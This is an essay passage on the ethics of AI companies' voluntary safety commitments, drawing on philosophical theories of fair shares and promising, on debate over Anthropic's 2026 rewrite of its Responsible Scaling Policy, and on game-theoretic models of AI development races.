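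A rival may deny that it has increased a careful developer's burden. Finley imagines six drowning children and three swimmers, each of whom can easily save two and can't save more than three. You save two, see that the other swimmers, Smith and Jones, won't help, and save a third. Jones says that even if he had helped, you and he would have had to save three each, so his refusal added nothing to your burden. Smith says the same. Two AI developers could make this excuse if either of them, racing alone, would have taken all of a pausing company's customers.

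Finley answers with an account of causation that Alvin Goldman developed for voting. A vote for the winning candidate contributes to the victory even if the candidate would have won without it. Similarly, Smith and Jones both contribute to your extra burden, because each one's refusal tends to produce it. Each of the racing developers would likewise share responsibility for the pausing company's losses.

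Taking up the slack can also be hard to sustain. Finley describes Mare Nostrum, an Italian naval programme that followed the sinking of a migrant ship off Lampedusa in 2013 and was credited with rescuing some 200,000 people in a year. Italy found it expensive and asked the rest of the European Union for help. The EU replaced it with an operation that critics said concentrated on border control, and thousands of people continued to die or go missing in the Mediterranean each year.

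These philosophers also disagree about whether anyone may force you to do the share that others leave undone. Miller thinks that doing this extra share is a humanitarian duty and not a requirement of justice. Stemplowska, in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, defends an enforceable duty in the context of protecting refugees. This disagreement matters for national laws. If the United States required a 60-day wait and China didn't, American developers would bear burdens that they wouldn't bear under a worldwide rule. On Stemplowska's view, this need not be an objection to the law, provided that the burden is reasonable and the wait does some good. But Fukuma complains that she doesn't explain what counts as reasonable.

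Both sides can agree about a precaution that is useless unless everyone takes it. Kugelberg and Stemplowska set aside cases where one person's efforts would achieve nothing, such as a rescue that needs all ten adults. If a lone pause would have no effect or backfire, the developer cannot take up any slack by pausing. The dispute over Murphy's limit matters when a lone pause would help people but cost the developer more than 5.

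### Duties to help and duties not to endanger

A more basic reason to doubt that Murphy's limit covers AI developers is that he applies it to duties to help, like those of the bystanders at Singer's pond, who didn't push the children in. A developer creates many of the dangers it is supposed to guard against.

Murphy himself treats prohibitions on harming people differently. They fall on each person separately, he writes, and "we are not in it together, but each on our own." A person is still fully bound by the duty not to kill when others ignore it and so make it more burdensome. A developer that knows its model is likely to help someone build a biological weapon can't release it on the ground that holding it back would mean a loss of 30 instead of 5.

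A safety standard can contain both kinds of duty:

| Measure | Danger that it reduces | Does Murphy's limit apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model and holding it back if it is dangerous | Harm from the developer's own product | No |
| Guarding a model's weights | Harm by thieves who steal the developer's model | Probably not |
| Sharing safety research with other companies | Harm from other companies' models | Yes |
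| Slowing down to give governments time to prepare | Harm from the pace of the whole industry | Partly, because the developer adds to that pace |

The disputed 60-day wait belongs mostly in the last row. If the developer would otherwise lose control of its own systems, waiting is part of its duty not to endanger people. If it has good control of its systems and would wait only to set an example, waiting is a way of helping, and Murphy's limit may apply.

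Duties not to endanger people have limits too. We let people drive, even though any driver might kill someone, because we would lose too much by banning cars. A developer could therefore argue that a pause is a reasonable precaution at 5 but not at 30. But careless companies would then determine how much risk the public has to accept. A haulage firm can't stop inspecting its brakes because its competitors have stopped and are winning contracts with lower prices, even though inspections now lose it more business than they used to.

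However, other people's behaviour can change which action is dangerous. A driver who keeps to the speed limit when everyone else in her lane is speeding may be more likely to cause a crash. If she speeds up a little, her reason is that matching their speed is safer for everybody, not that their wrongdoing permits hers. Some developers defend their place at the frontier in the same way.

### "If we stop, others will do it anyway"

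The simplest version of this defence is that if we don't build a dangerous model, a rival will soon build one that is just as dangerous. Stopping would therefore protect nobody and leave us much worse off, so we may continue.

The argument that someone else would do the same thing anyway justifies too much, since a hired killer could also say that the client would have found someone else. Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shooter affects whether the victim dies, but both act wrongly. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The claim that someone else would do the same thing may also be false. A rival might take another year, and a year could matter a lot for safety.

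The stronger version of the argument is that a careful developer makes everyone safer by staying at the frontier. It can do safety research on the most capable models, show that precautions are affordable, and take customers who would otherwise use something worse. This is close to Anthropic's reason for not promising to pause alone. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 12% if the careful developer takes part and 14% if it leaves. Its own models account for 3 of the 12 percentage points, but its work reduces the risk from other companies by 5 points.

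On these numbers, the argument has force because the same people face all the risks. Each of them is safer if the developer stays, so it is hard to say whom the developer wrongs by staying. The public's claim to safety, at least as a contractualist understands it, seems to support its decision to stay.

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, could take a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. Williams thought utilitarians would tell George to accept, and that this advice overlooked his special responsibility for what he himself does. A slave trader, too, might have claimed that captives suffered less on his ships than on his competitors', but even if true, this wouldn't have justified the trade.

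A developer can reply that slavery is wrong however considerately someone practises it, while building AI is wrong only if it is too dangerous. That seems fair, but the developer's defence then depends on the size of the risk, and so on figures like the invented 12% and 14%.

Every rival can make the same argument. Suppose three companies are at the frontier, and each says truthfully that the danger would rise from 12% to 14% if it alone dropped out. All three could be right even if stopping together would reduce the danger to almost nothing. Each company would then have a good reason not to drop out alone but no reason to refuse a joint pause.

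The company making the argument also profits from believing it. Hobbes said that "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause", and that a judge who would gain from one side's victory has taken a bribe, though an unavoidable one. A developer's interest is a good reason to have outsiders check its claim, even though it doesn't make the claim false. They could ask what the developer has done at the frontier that it couldn't have done from slightly behind, and whether its rivals copy its precautions.

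Even if a developer reduces the total risk by taking the place of a less careful company, that does not excuse it for dropping its voluntary standard. The argument depends on the developer being more careful than the company that would replace it, and each precaution it abandons to keep up reduces that difference.

### Regan on cooperating with whoever is willing

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) explains how people can each do the best they can, given what the others are doing, and still get a poor result. Regan imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The numbers are units of benefit to everyone.

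| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, each is doing the best thing available, because pushing alone would reduce the benefit from 6 to 0. Both therefore satisfy act utilitarianism, although pushing together would have been better. They would also satisfy it if they both pushed.

A conditional safety rule can get stuck in the same way. If each developer has to follow the full standard only when all the others do, they all obey the rule even when none of them follows the standard, because each can truthfully say it is waiting for the rest. They also obey it when they all follow the standard. Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong protections would never require a delay if all its competitors made the same promise and waited for the same evidence.

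Regan's remedy is to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, and to produce the best results possible given how everyone else behaves. In outline, each person should:

1. Be willing to take part in a joint plan, without waiting for others to act first.
2. Find out who else is willing.
3. Predict what the unwilling people will do.
4. Identify the plan that would let the willing people do the most good in these circumstances.
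5. Carry out their own part of it.

If Whiff and Poof are both willing to cooperate, they will both push. If Poof is unwilling and won't push, Whiff shouldn't either. Regan argued that a theory can't guarantee this result just by telling each person which act to perform. It must also require them to look for partners when they decide.

The important change is that developers would respond to one another's willingness as well as their conduct. Three willing developers would adopt the full standard together, even if none had started. If two were willing and the third refused, the two would base their plan on the effects of partial restraint. With the harm figures used earlier to compare rules, they would adopt the full standard if restraint by two companies helped and keep to the voluntary standard if it backfired.

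Before anyone paused, a group of adopters would therefore have to say what they would accept if others joined, agree on a starting date so that nobody had to go first, and let outsiders verify that they were following the plan. They would also have to revise the plan when a company joined or left. A developer that only published a conditional commitment and waited for its rivals to respond would not be doing its part.

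The plan can assign adopters different tasks. If a reckless company refused to join, one adopter might pause and lend its researchers to another, which would stay at the frontier. OpenAI's promise in its Charter to assist a careful rival is similar.

Regan's approach works best for people who all want the best overall result. Companies also want to make money, and one of them could pretend to be willing to cooperate so that the others slow down. Those others would then be in the position of someone who pushes the button alone.

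Regan also does not limit what a plan may demand of a single member. If three adopters agreed that one of them should pause and lose 30, they could share the loss so that each lost 10. That is still twice Murphy's limit, but a cooperator would have to accept it if no other plan did as much good.

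## Promises and reliance: how a voluntary commitment can bind

A developer that has already done its fair share may still have to wait 14 days before a release because it said it would. Before it said so, it had no more duty to wait 14 days than 13 or 15. David Hume thought the power to create a duty by speaking was so strange that he compared it to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ.

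Philosophers have explained in several ways how promises bind those who make them. Each explanation has its own conditions for making a promise, and a company that publishes a safety policy meets some of these conditions more easily than others.

### Promising as a useful practice

Hume argued that people invented promising because they do better when they can count on one another's future help. They adopted a form of words that puts the speaker's reputation at stake. Self-interest gives everyone a reason to keep their word, and moral feeling adds to it as they see how much the practice benefits them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that Hume thought a promise wouldn't make sense without the practice.

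John Rawls also treated promising as a practice with rules, like baseball, where nobody can hit a home run unless the game exists. Its central rule is that someone who says "I promise to do X" in appropriate circumstances must do X, unless an excusing condition applies. The promise must be voluntary and deliberate, and the practice must be just. Someone who uses the practice to win trust and then breaks its rule free-rides on the people who keep their promises, which violates fair play.

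Ronquist, in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, sees one attraction of this approach in its explanation of why we can create duties by promising but not in other ways we might imagine, which is that we have a social practice only for promising. T. M. Scanlon objected that the approach misidentifies the victim. If you promise me a lift and don't turn up, you seem to have wronged me, not everyone who benefits from promising. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, defends Hume and accepts the awkward consequence that you don't owe the lift to me in particular. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace prefer a hybrid, in which the practice explains why you have a duty and my disappointed expectations explain why you wronged me.

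Whether a safety policy is a promise would then depend on the practice its writers and readers share. Companies have made contracts for centuries, but they have published frontier safety policies only since 2023. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, says that no version of its Responsible Scaling Policy made very clear what a "commitment" was or what would happen if the company broke one. So Anthropic may have had no settled rule to break. But "commit" is an ordinary English word, and a company that gives it a special meaning should tell people.

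### Promising as giving assurance

Scanlon thinks a promise binds because of what it leads another person to expect. His Principle F sets out when A has to do something for B:

1. A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do it.
2. A knows that B wants to be assured of this.
3. A is trying to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe it has succeeded.
4. B knows that A has these intentions and beliefs.
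5. A intends B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and intention.

A must then do what B expects, unless B consents to something else or A has a special justification. The last three conditions ensure that everything is in the open between A and B.

A's promise can bind even if B loses nothing by relying on it. The Pomona College course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) discuss Scanlon's case of the guilty secret. You know an embarrassing story about a man, and he asks you to promise not to tell it. He would do nothing differently without your promise, but he still wants to be sure you won't tell. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's more demanding account, a promise is an invitation to rely on someone, and breaking it wrongs only a person who suffers some loss as a result.

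The assurance account has trouble explaining how a promise can bind someone nobody believes. Scanlon considers a profligate friend who has broken so many promises that his latest one gives no assurance. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, objects that Scanlon's approach wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises, and defends a modified version. Without a change like this, an AI company could break so many promises that its later ones would not bind it, while a company with a good record would remain bound.

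Scanlon's account may also be circular. When A makes B a promise, B's best reason to expect A to keep it is that A has a duty to, but on Scanlon's account A has no duty until B expects A to keep it. This is less of a problem for a company that gives people other reasons to expect it to keep its commitment, such as hiring staff to carry out its policy.

### Promising as handing over authority

According to Joseph Raz and David Owens, a promise gives the other person authority over what you do. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me, and I can also release you from the promise. Owens thinks people often want this authority for its own sake, as well as wanting to know what will happen. Raz emphasises that it makes cooperation and relationships of trust possible.

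A promise also changes how someone should make decisions. In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, Owens describes people who have made a promise and are then tempted by some other entertainment. They disregard its attractions rather than weigh them against the promise. Similarly, a developer that has promised to wait 14 days shouldn't reconsider every morning in light of the sales it is losing. Raz thinks a promise excludes most competing reasons but not all, so the developer could still consider whether waiting had become dangerous.

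Raz holds that we have the power to promise because it is desirable for us to have it. Murphy thinks this is a strange way to show that a power exists. If a university's rules let the dean suspend students for protesting in the library, the dean has that power, even if it would be better for a faculty committee to have it. It would be useful if AI companies could bind themselves to safety standards while governments hesitate. Raz's view implies that this usefulness helps to show they already can, while Murphy's implies that it is only a reason to build a practice that would let them.

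### Can a company's policy be a promise?

Raz includes institutions among those who can have such powers, though he says the value of the powers then needs a somewhat different explanation. Seana Shiffrin's account, which stresses the role of promises in close personal relationships, is harder to extend to a company. Scanlon's conditions mention knowledge and intentions. A company has no mind of its own, but its board can adopt a policy knowing what readers will take from it, and that is probably close enough to meet those conditions.

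A corporate promise also has to outlast the people who made it. If a company's promises lapsed whenever it changed its chief executive, nobody would give it a ten-year loan. Anthropic therefore can't excuse itself from earlier promises on the grounds that some of the people who rewrote its policy in 2026 hadn't worked there in 2023. Deciding who can make a promise on the company's behalf is harder. A board-approved policy clearly counts, but a researcher's assurance at a party probably doesn't, unless the company knows that its staff are giving such assurances and lets people go on believing them.

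A promise also needs a recipient. A policy on a website often names none, but it could still be a promise, since a shop can promise refunds to customers it has never met. Hallie Liberto has argued that someone can accept a promise after it has begun to bind, and Stephen Darwall requires only that the recipient accept the promise or at least not reject it. The Seoul commitments are easier to treat as promises than a company's own policy, because companies made them at a summit where governments were asking for them.

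Some people rely on a developer's safety policy much more than others. An engineer may take a job because of it, and a legislator may put off a bill. Most people a dangerous model could kill have never heard of the policy, so they expect nothing from it. Small children can't form the expectations that Scanlon's account requires. The developer still has an ordinary duty not to endanger any of these people, but that duty doesn't come from a promise.

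Liberman (2020) calls a promise marginal for a theory if the theory struggles to explain why the promise has any moral force. A safety policy addressed to the whole world looks marginal for the assurance and authority accounts, though both could explain the force of a promise to the developer's own staff.

### Vows, predictions and statements of policy

Several kinds of statement can sound like promises and bind in other ways.

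| Kind of statement | How a developer might word it | What it owes if it changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | We promise you that we will wait 14 days. | To wait anyway, unless you release it or it has a strong justification |
| Vow | We solemnly resolve always to wait 14 days. | To remain faithful to its resolution, though perhaps to nobody in particular |
| Prediction | We expect to wait 14 days. | To correct anyone who is relying on the prediction |
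| Present policy | Our current policy is to wait 14 days. | To tell people that the policy has changed |

Philosophers disagree about what a vow is. Aquinas regarded vows as promises to God. Alida Liberman treats them as a kind of resolution and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a person can't revoke some vows. If a safety policy were a vow, it could bind the company even though nobody had accepted it, but nobody outside the company would have a right to demand that the company keep it.

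People discussing Anthropic's policy often talk about being tied to the mast. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to untie him even if he begs. This works because the crew hold him there after he has changed his mind. A company that can rewrite its own policy can release itself, so how tightly it is bound depends on what would stop it from doing so.

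### What remains of a promise its maker can revise

Hobbes thought nobody could be bound to himself alone, because "he that can bind, can release". A company that can change its policy at any time and for any reason can release itself in much the same way, so it has only stated its current policy, even if it used the word "commit".

But few revision clauses have to mean that. Murphy suggests that someone who accepts an invitation makes a conditional promise to come unless something significant happens, and to give warning as soon as possible if it does. A guest can stay home with a sick child but can't go to a better party instead. We could read a safety policy the same way, as a promise to follow it unless the developer finds a serious reason to change it. On this reading, the developer still has several duties despite the revision clause.

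The developer should give notice before it departs from its policy, and early enough for people to respond. If it announces on day 10 that it has abolished its 14-day wait and releases the model that afternoon, the notice comes too late to help anyone. Legislators who had postponed a bill because of the policy would need months to respond.

The developer should also publish its reasons for any change, because a clause that allows changes for serious reasons is of little use if nobody can find out what they were. Lost revenue shouldn't normally count as a serious reason, since the developer knew that waiting would cost money and made the promise for the occasions when it would be tempted not to wait. New tests would count if they showed that the fourteenth day of waiting achieved nothing, or that the wait gave thieves more time to steal the model.

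Finally, a developer that breaks its commitment may have to repair the harm to people who relied on it. It could let employees who joined because of the old policy keep their unvested shares if they leave, and it could replace the protection it removed with an equally good one. It should also keep as much of the original promise as it can. A developer that can't manage the 14 days it promised may still owe 10, just as someone who promised to quit smoking and has one cigarette still shouldn't have a second.

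These duties are weaker than the duty to perform. According to the Pomona College notes, Principle F requires people to do what they led others to expect, whereas Scanlon's other principles about expectations allow them to give a warning instead. The weaker principles fit a revisable policy well. They also apply to a company that never meant to promise anything but carelessly let people think it had.

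### The February 2026 rewrite

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its general promise to pause, people disagreed about whether it had broken its word. The most detailed defence came from Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite after joining Anthropic.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that Anthropic could always revise its policy and that he had expected the first version to change a great deal. He would have argued for a far less ambitious one if he had known people would treat it as sacred. But he concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

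He also thinks the old policy had begun to do harm. Its requirements for systems that could help malicious users had worked well because they were ambitious but achievable. The next level seemed to require protection against theft by governments, which he thought Anthropic could achieve in time only by pausing, possibly for years, or taking some almost equally drastic step. Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline wouldn't arrive soon. Because the company would suffer badly if it declared that a model had crossed the line, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were less capable, or safeguards more adequate, than they were. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

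He also argues that such policies were always meant to speed up work on safeguards and prepare the way for regulation. He says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that he never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone while others carried on.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, gives a different account in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He writes that Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. They also said he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. As evidence, he quotes a public exchange in which someone complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

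Hubinger now says he was describing the text and made no claim about whether Anthropic would change it. Habryka compares this to a website that assures a user it will never share private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them. The comparison is strongest for people who can't undo what they did in reliance on the assurance. The user has already sent the messages, much as an employee may already have turned down another job. If the website gave notice and changed the rule only for future messages, its users would have much less to complain about.

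Another commenter says many people relied on the promise to pause when they made career decisions. Karnofsky suspects there is some truth in this but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made plans as a result. It is fair to want those specifics, though Anthropic is well placed to ask its own employees why they joined. Thomas accepts that the policy played some part in attracting people worried about safety, but he thinks an earlier impression, that Anthropic wouldn't push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, mattered more.

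| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause under certain conditions, and could revise its policy | The published text |
| Supporters of such policies expected exceptions for reckless rivals | METR's introduction to them, and Karnofsky's earlier writing |
| An Anthropic researcher publicly described the conditions for pausing as clear commitments | Hubinger's comments, though he disputes what they imply |
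| Staff privately said that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast | Habryka's recollection |
| The old policy put pressure on risk assessments | Karnofsky's recollection |
| People chose jobs because of the policy | Critics' general claims, and Thomas's partial agreement |

Thomas also partly supports Habryka's account. He says much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thinks this showed poor judgment, and he includes himself in the criticism.

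Zvi Mowshowitz's main concern is trust. He thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to cooperate. He would like Anthropic to say that it "intends" to do things rather than that it is "committed" to them. But he gives it credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it. He has also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic later pauses for a long time at real cost to itself. The halt to general releases that Amodei announced in November could become such a pause.

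Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy because it was unworkable, but should still answer for having made it. Neither he nor Mowshowitz claims that Anthropic should have kept the policy merely because it had promised to. Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a commitment. But if a company may drop a promise whenever that would be better on the merits, the promise adds nothing to the reasons the company already had. Karnofsky does want some friction in the process, and he spent about a year pushing for this revision. Friction slows changes to a policy, but a promise is supposed to give the company a reason not to make them.

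### What the accounts of promising conclude

On Hume's account, the main question is how the rewrite affected the practice of promising. If readers conclude that no company means what it says about safety, careful companies lose a useful way to show that they are careful. Karnofsky expects the opposite danger, that companies will discredit such policies by holding to impossible commitments until the last moment and then abandoning them. The two sides disagree about consequences, and neither has much evidence yet.

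Rawls's principle gives the critics a better argument. If staff used the language of commitment to recruit people and answer critics, Anthropic gained the trust that a promise brings, and it would be unfair for the company to claim that readers should have noticed the revision clause. The argument depends on how common such statements were, and most of the evidence for that comes from people's memories.

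On Scanlon's account, Anthropic did not owe everyone the same thing. Some employees may have believed that Anthropic would pause, and Anthropic may have wanted them to believe it. If so, it owed them either what they expected or a very good justification. Habryka, however, had told staff for years that their security goals were unachievable and that Anthropic would change them, so nobody succeeded in assuring him. His best complaint is that people dismissed his correct prediction, not that they broke a promise to him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, likewise said that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

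The authority account is the most favourable to Anthropic. Nobody outside the company had the right to release it from the policy or to insist that it comply. Staff who invited Habryka to hold Anthropic to its thresholds may have seemed to be giving him such a right, but a researcher can't give away a power that the board has kept. On this account, Anthropic may have promised only to revise its policy in the way it had described, and there is little sign that it broke that promise.

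The lesser duties are easier to assess. Anthropic explained its reasons at length and changed the policy before releasing a model that breached it, which is much better than admitting a breach afterwards. But Thomas says that discussion of a change was widely accessible to staff by January 2025, while most outsiders learned about it over a year later, when it took effect. Anyone choosing a job during that year would have wanted to know. Anthropic's record is weakest on repair, because Karnofsky and the critics were still arguing about whether anyone had relied on the policy.

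Anthropic may also have changed the policy for convenience. Karnofsky's worries about distorted risk assessments are serious and have nothing to do with profit. But he also complained that the policy might require a long pause that would damage the company and do the public little good. The promise was meant for a situation much like this, except that he had come to doubt the pause would help.

### When the promisor could see it coming

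Karnofsky's case depends partly on changed circumstances. He says such policies appeared when the prospects for strong AI regulation were roughly at their peak, and that anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would now treat another company's pause as an opportunity.

Common rules were already absent, however, when Anthropic made its promise. Its policy was the first of this kind, so no rival had made a comparable promise. The danger that incautious developers would rush ahead while cautious ones slowed down was also well known. METR raised it in its introduction to such policies and suggested a clause for that situation. A developer could continue if it thought its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, including intensive lobbying, but it would have to tell its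 staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic included a much narrower exception in its 2023 policy, for an extreme emergency. When a promisor knows about a risk and leaves it out of the exceptions, the natural conclusion is that it has accepted the risk. Hobbes took a similar view of fears that were already present when someone made a covenant. Anthropic could have said that its promise would lapse if Congress hadn't acted by 2026. It knew how to tie a promise to the timing of a law, because two months before the policy it had joined other companies in the White House commitments, which they intended to last until regulation came into force.

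The difficulty of meeting the security requirements was also at least partly foreseeable. Karnofsky writes that he already thought companies couldn't protect their models against governments if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting companies to object to anything they couldn't do and hoping that someone would eventually find a solution. His account shows that a well-informed supporter could see the problem, but not what Anthropic's leaders believed, since he didn't work there then.

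A difficulty you foresaw can still be a reason not to keep a promise. Suppose you promise to drive a friend to the airport, knowing that your car often breaks down. If it won't start that morning, you have no obligation to drive her, because you can't. But you should have warned her about the car, and you should probably pay for a taxi. You would owe her much less if your car had been reliable and a falling tree had hit it.

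A developer whose rivals never followed is like the driver with the unreliable car. If waiting while rivals go ahead would now put the public in more danger, the developer shouldn't wait, and the people it promised to protect would presumably release it from the promise if it could ask them. That would be a special justification of the kind Scanlon allows. But Karnofsky didn't claim that such an emergency had prompted the rewrite, and he said he didn't think the catastrophic risk from current AI was high. If waiting would only lose the developer some customers to a rival that never promised to wait, the developer knew about that risk when it made the promise.

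## Models and experiments: whether one party's commitment changes what others do

Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on a prediction that rivals will copy a developer that goes first. If he is right, a 14-day wait does good beyond its effect on one company's models, and the case for adopting a standard early becomes much stronger. Because nobody can run a controlled trial on frontier developers, researchers have built mathematical models of self-interested competitors and paid volunteers to play similar games.

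### Three models of a race

A model can show which assumptions would lead a rival to follow. But the players are assumed to care only about their own payoffs, so the model can't show that racing is permissible whenever it benefits a developer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set at random between 0 and 1 in the examples below, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 0 under full "enmity", the same as a disaster, and at 0.5 under half enmity.

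Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when every team makes its best reply to the others.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% |

Knowing who is ahead makes things worse here, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

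Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, use a race of about 100 rounds between two companies. Precautions cost a company 1 per round, and skipping them makes it 1.5 times as fast. The companies share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins 10,000. A company that skips precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. These are the average payoffs per round to company A, for two levels of that risk:

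| Outcome for company A | 60% risk | 75% risk |
|---|---|---|
| A skips precautions, its rival is careful | 61 | 38 |
| Both are careful | 51 | 51 |
| Both skip precautions | 31 | 19 |
| A is careful, its rival skips precautions | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At a risk of 60% the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 75% they are in an assurance game, so which game they are in depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. Below a risk of about a third, both companies do better if neither takes precautions, but the model counts only their own losses, not the public's.

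*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance with no finish line. Each firm chooses its speed and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means going at top speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety knowledge.

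A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single disaster rate, the effective hazard, and find two boundaries:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, they could settle into either racing or pacing.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a race by both firms isn't.

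In one example, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a leader can't achieve this just by slowing down. If it paces until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, its payoff is 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would get by racing. The loss is only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximising firm would still race.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies three obstacles to slowing down: impatience for profit, the danger a firm imposes on others, and competition for the prize. A rival's restraint might ease the competition, but it wouldn't make other firms less impatient for profit.

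### A rival facing an unconditional promise

Suppose one company binds itself to take every precaution whatever its rival does. The three models imply different replies from a self-interested rival.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, one team's commitment to safety makes its rival more careful. When two teams are at full enmity and neither knows its own or the other's capability, both normally choose a safety level of 0.5. If one commits to a level of 1, a rival that chooses s wins with probability 1 − s²/2. To maximise its expected payoff, s(1 − s²/2), the rival chooses a safety level of about 0.82. It will probably win anyway, so it gains less by cutting corners and has more to lose. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, and the committed team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

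The benefit depends on the first team keeping its commitment. Once the rival had settled on 0.82, the first team could raise its payoff to about 0.43 by secretly cutting its safety to 0.70. A rival that suspected this would take fewer precautions too. The benefit also nearly disappears with more teams. If one of five teams committed to full safety, the other four would race much as four teams normally do, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 80% to about 75%.

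In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if one firm promised to pace unconditionally, its rival would gain by racing whenever the hazard was below the upper boundary. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers from their example, the rival's payoff would be 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing. If the other firm would race in response, the rival's payoff from racing would fall to 0.345. This threat makes pacing worthwhile for the rival, and a promise never to retaliate would remove it.

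Under the payoffs in Han and colleagues, whether a company does better by matching a firmly careful rival depends on the risk. At a 60% risk, the company would skip precautions, because its payoff would be 61 instead of 51. At 75%, it would take them, since skipping them would lower its payoff from 51 to 38.

A competitor clause can therefore do some good if it gives a rival a reason to act safely. But retaliating would mean racing too, which would also endanger people outside the industry. A developer could instead keep its own precautions and make a less dangerous threat, such as withholding cooperation or licences from that rival.

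A company must also notice that a rival has broken ranks before it can retaliate. AI companies can keep models secret for months before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer delay in detection makes pacing harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk. In the example, breaking ranks is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and approaches 0.417 if it never does. This supports placing independent evaluators inside the companies. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish anyone, which helps explain why information does so much harm in that model.

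### Pledges that take effect only if others join

Han and colleagues also let companies sign a pledge to take precautions, which takes effect only if both sign. They compare five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful signer | Yes | Takes precautions if both companies sign, otherwise skips them |
| Punisher | Yes | Does the same, and punishes a co-signer that cheats |
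| Cheat | Yes | Skips precautions |
| Open risk-taker | No | Skips precautions |
| Lone careful company | No | Always takes precautions |

A company that punishes a cheat slows it down but also loses some speed itself. In another version, an outside institution punishes cheats instead of the companies doing so. Nobody punishes a company that never signed. The simulation has 100 companies, which tend to copy whichever strategies earn more and occasionally try one at random.

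Companies that openly take risks come to dominate when the risk is low, punishers dominate when it is intermediate, and lone careful companies dominate when it is high. The pledge works well if a punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to reduce the cheat's by 1. If the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, some cheats survive. Halving an institution's penalty also leaves more unsafe development in the range where companies would race even though they would be better off if both were careful.

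Without sanctions, the pledge fails in the prisoner's dilemma. At a 60% risk, a company that broke the pledge would get 61 and leave its faithful partner with 0.6, so the partner would learn nothing from the other company's signature. At 75%, a company that broke the pledge would get 38, compared with 51 for keeping it. Two companies could then keep a pledge without sanctions, provided each believed the other would, although racing would remain a second stable outcome of the kind Regan described.

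This result supports conditional commitments much more than unconditional ones. The successful signers offer to take precautions but race if the other company refuses, so they never take precautions alone.

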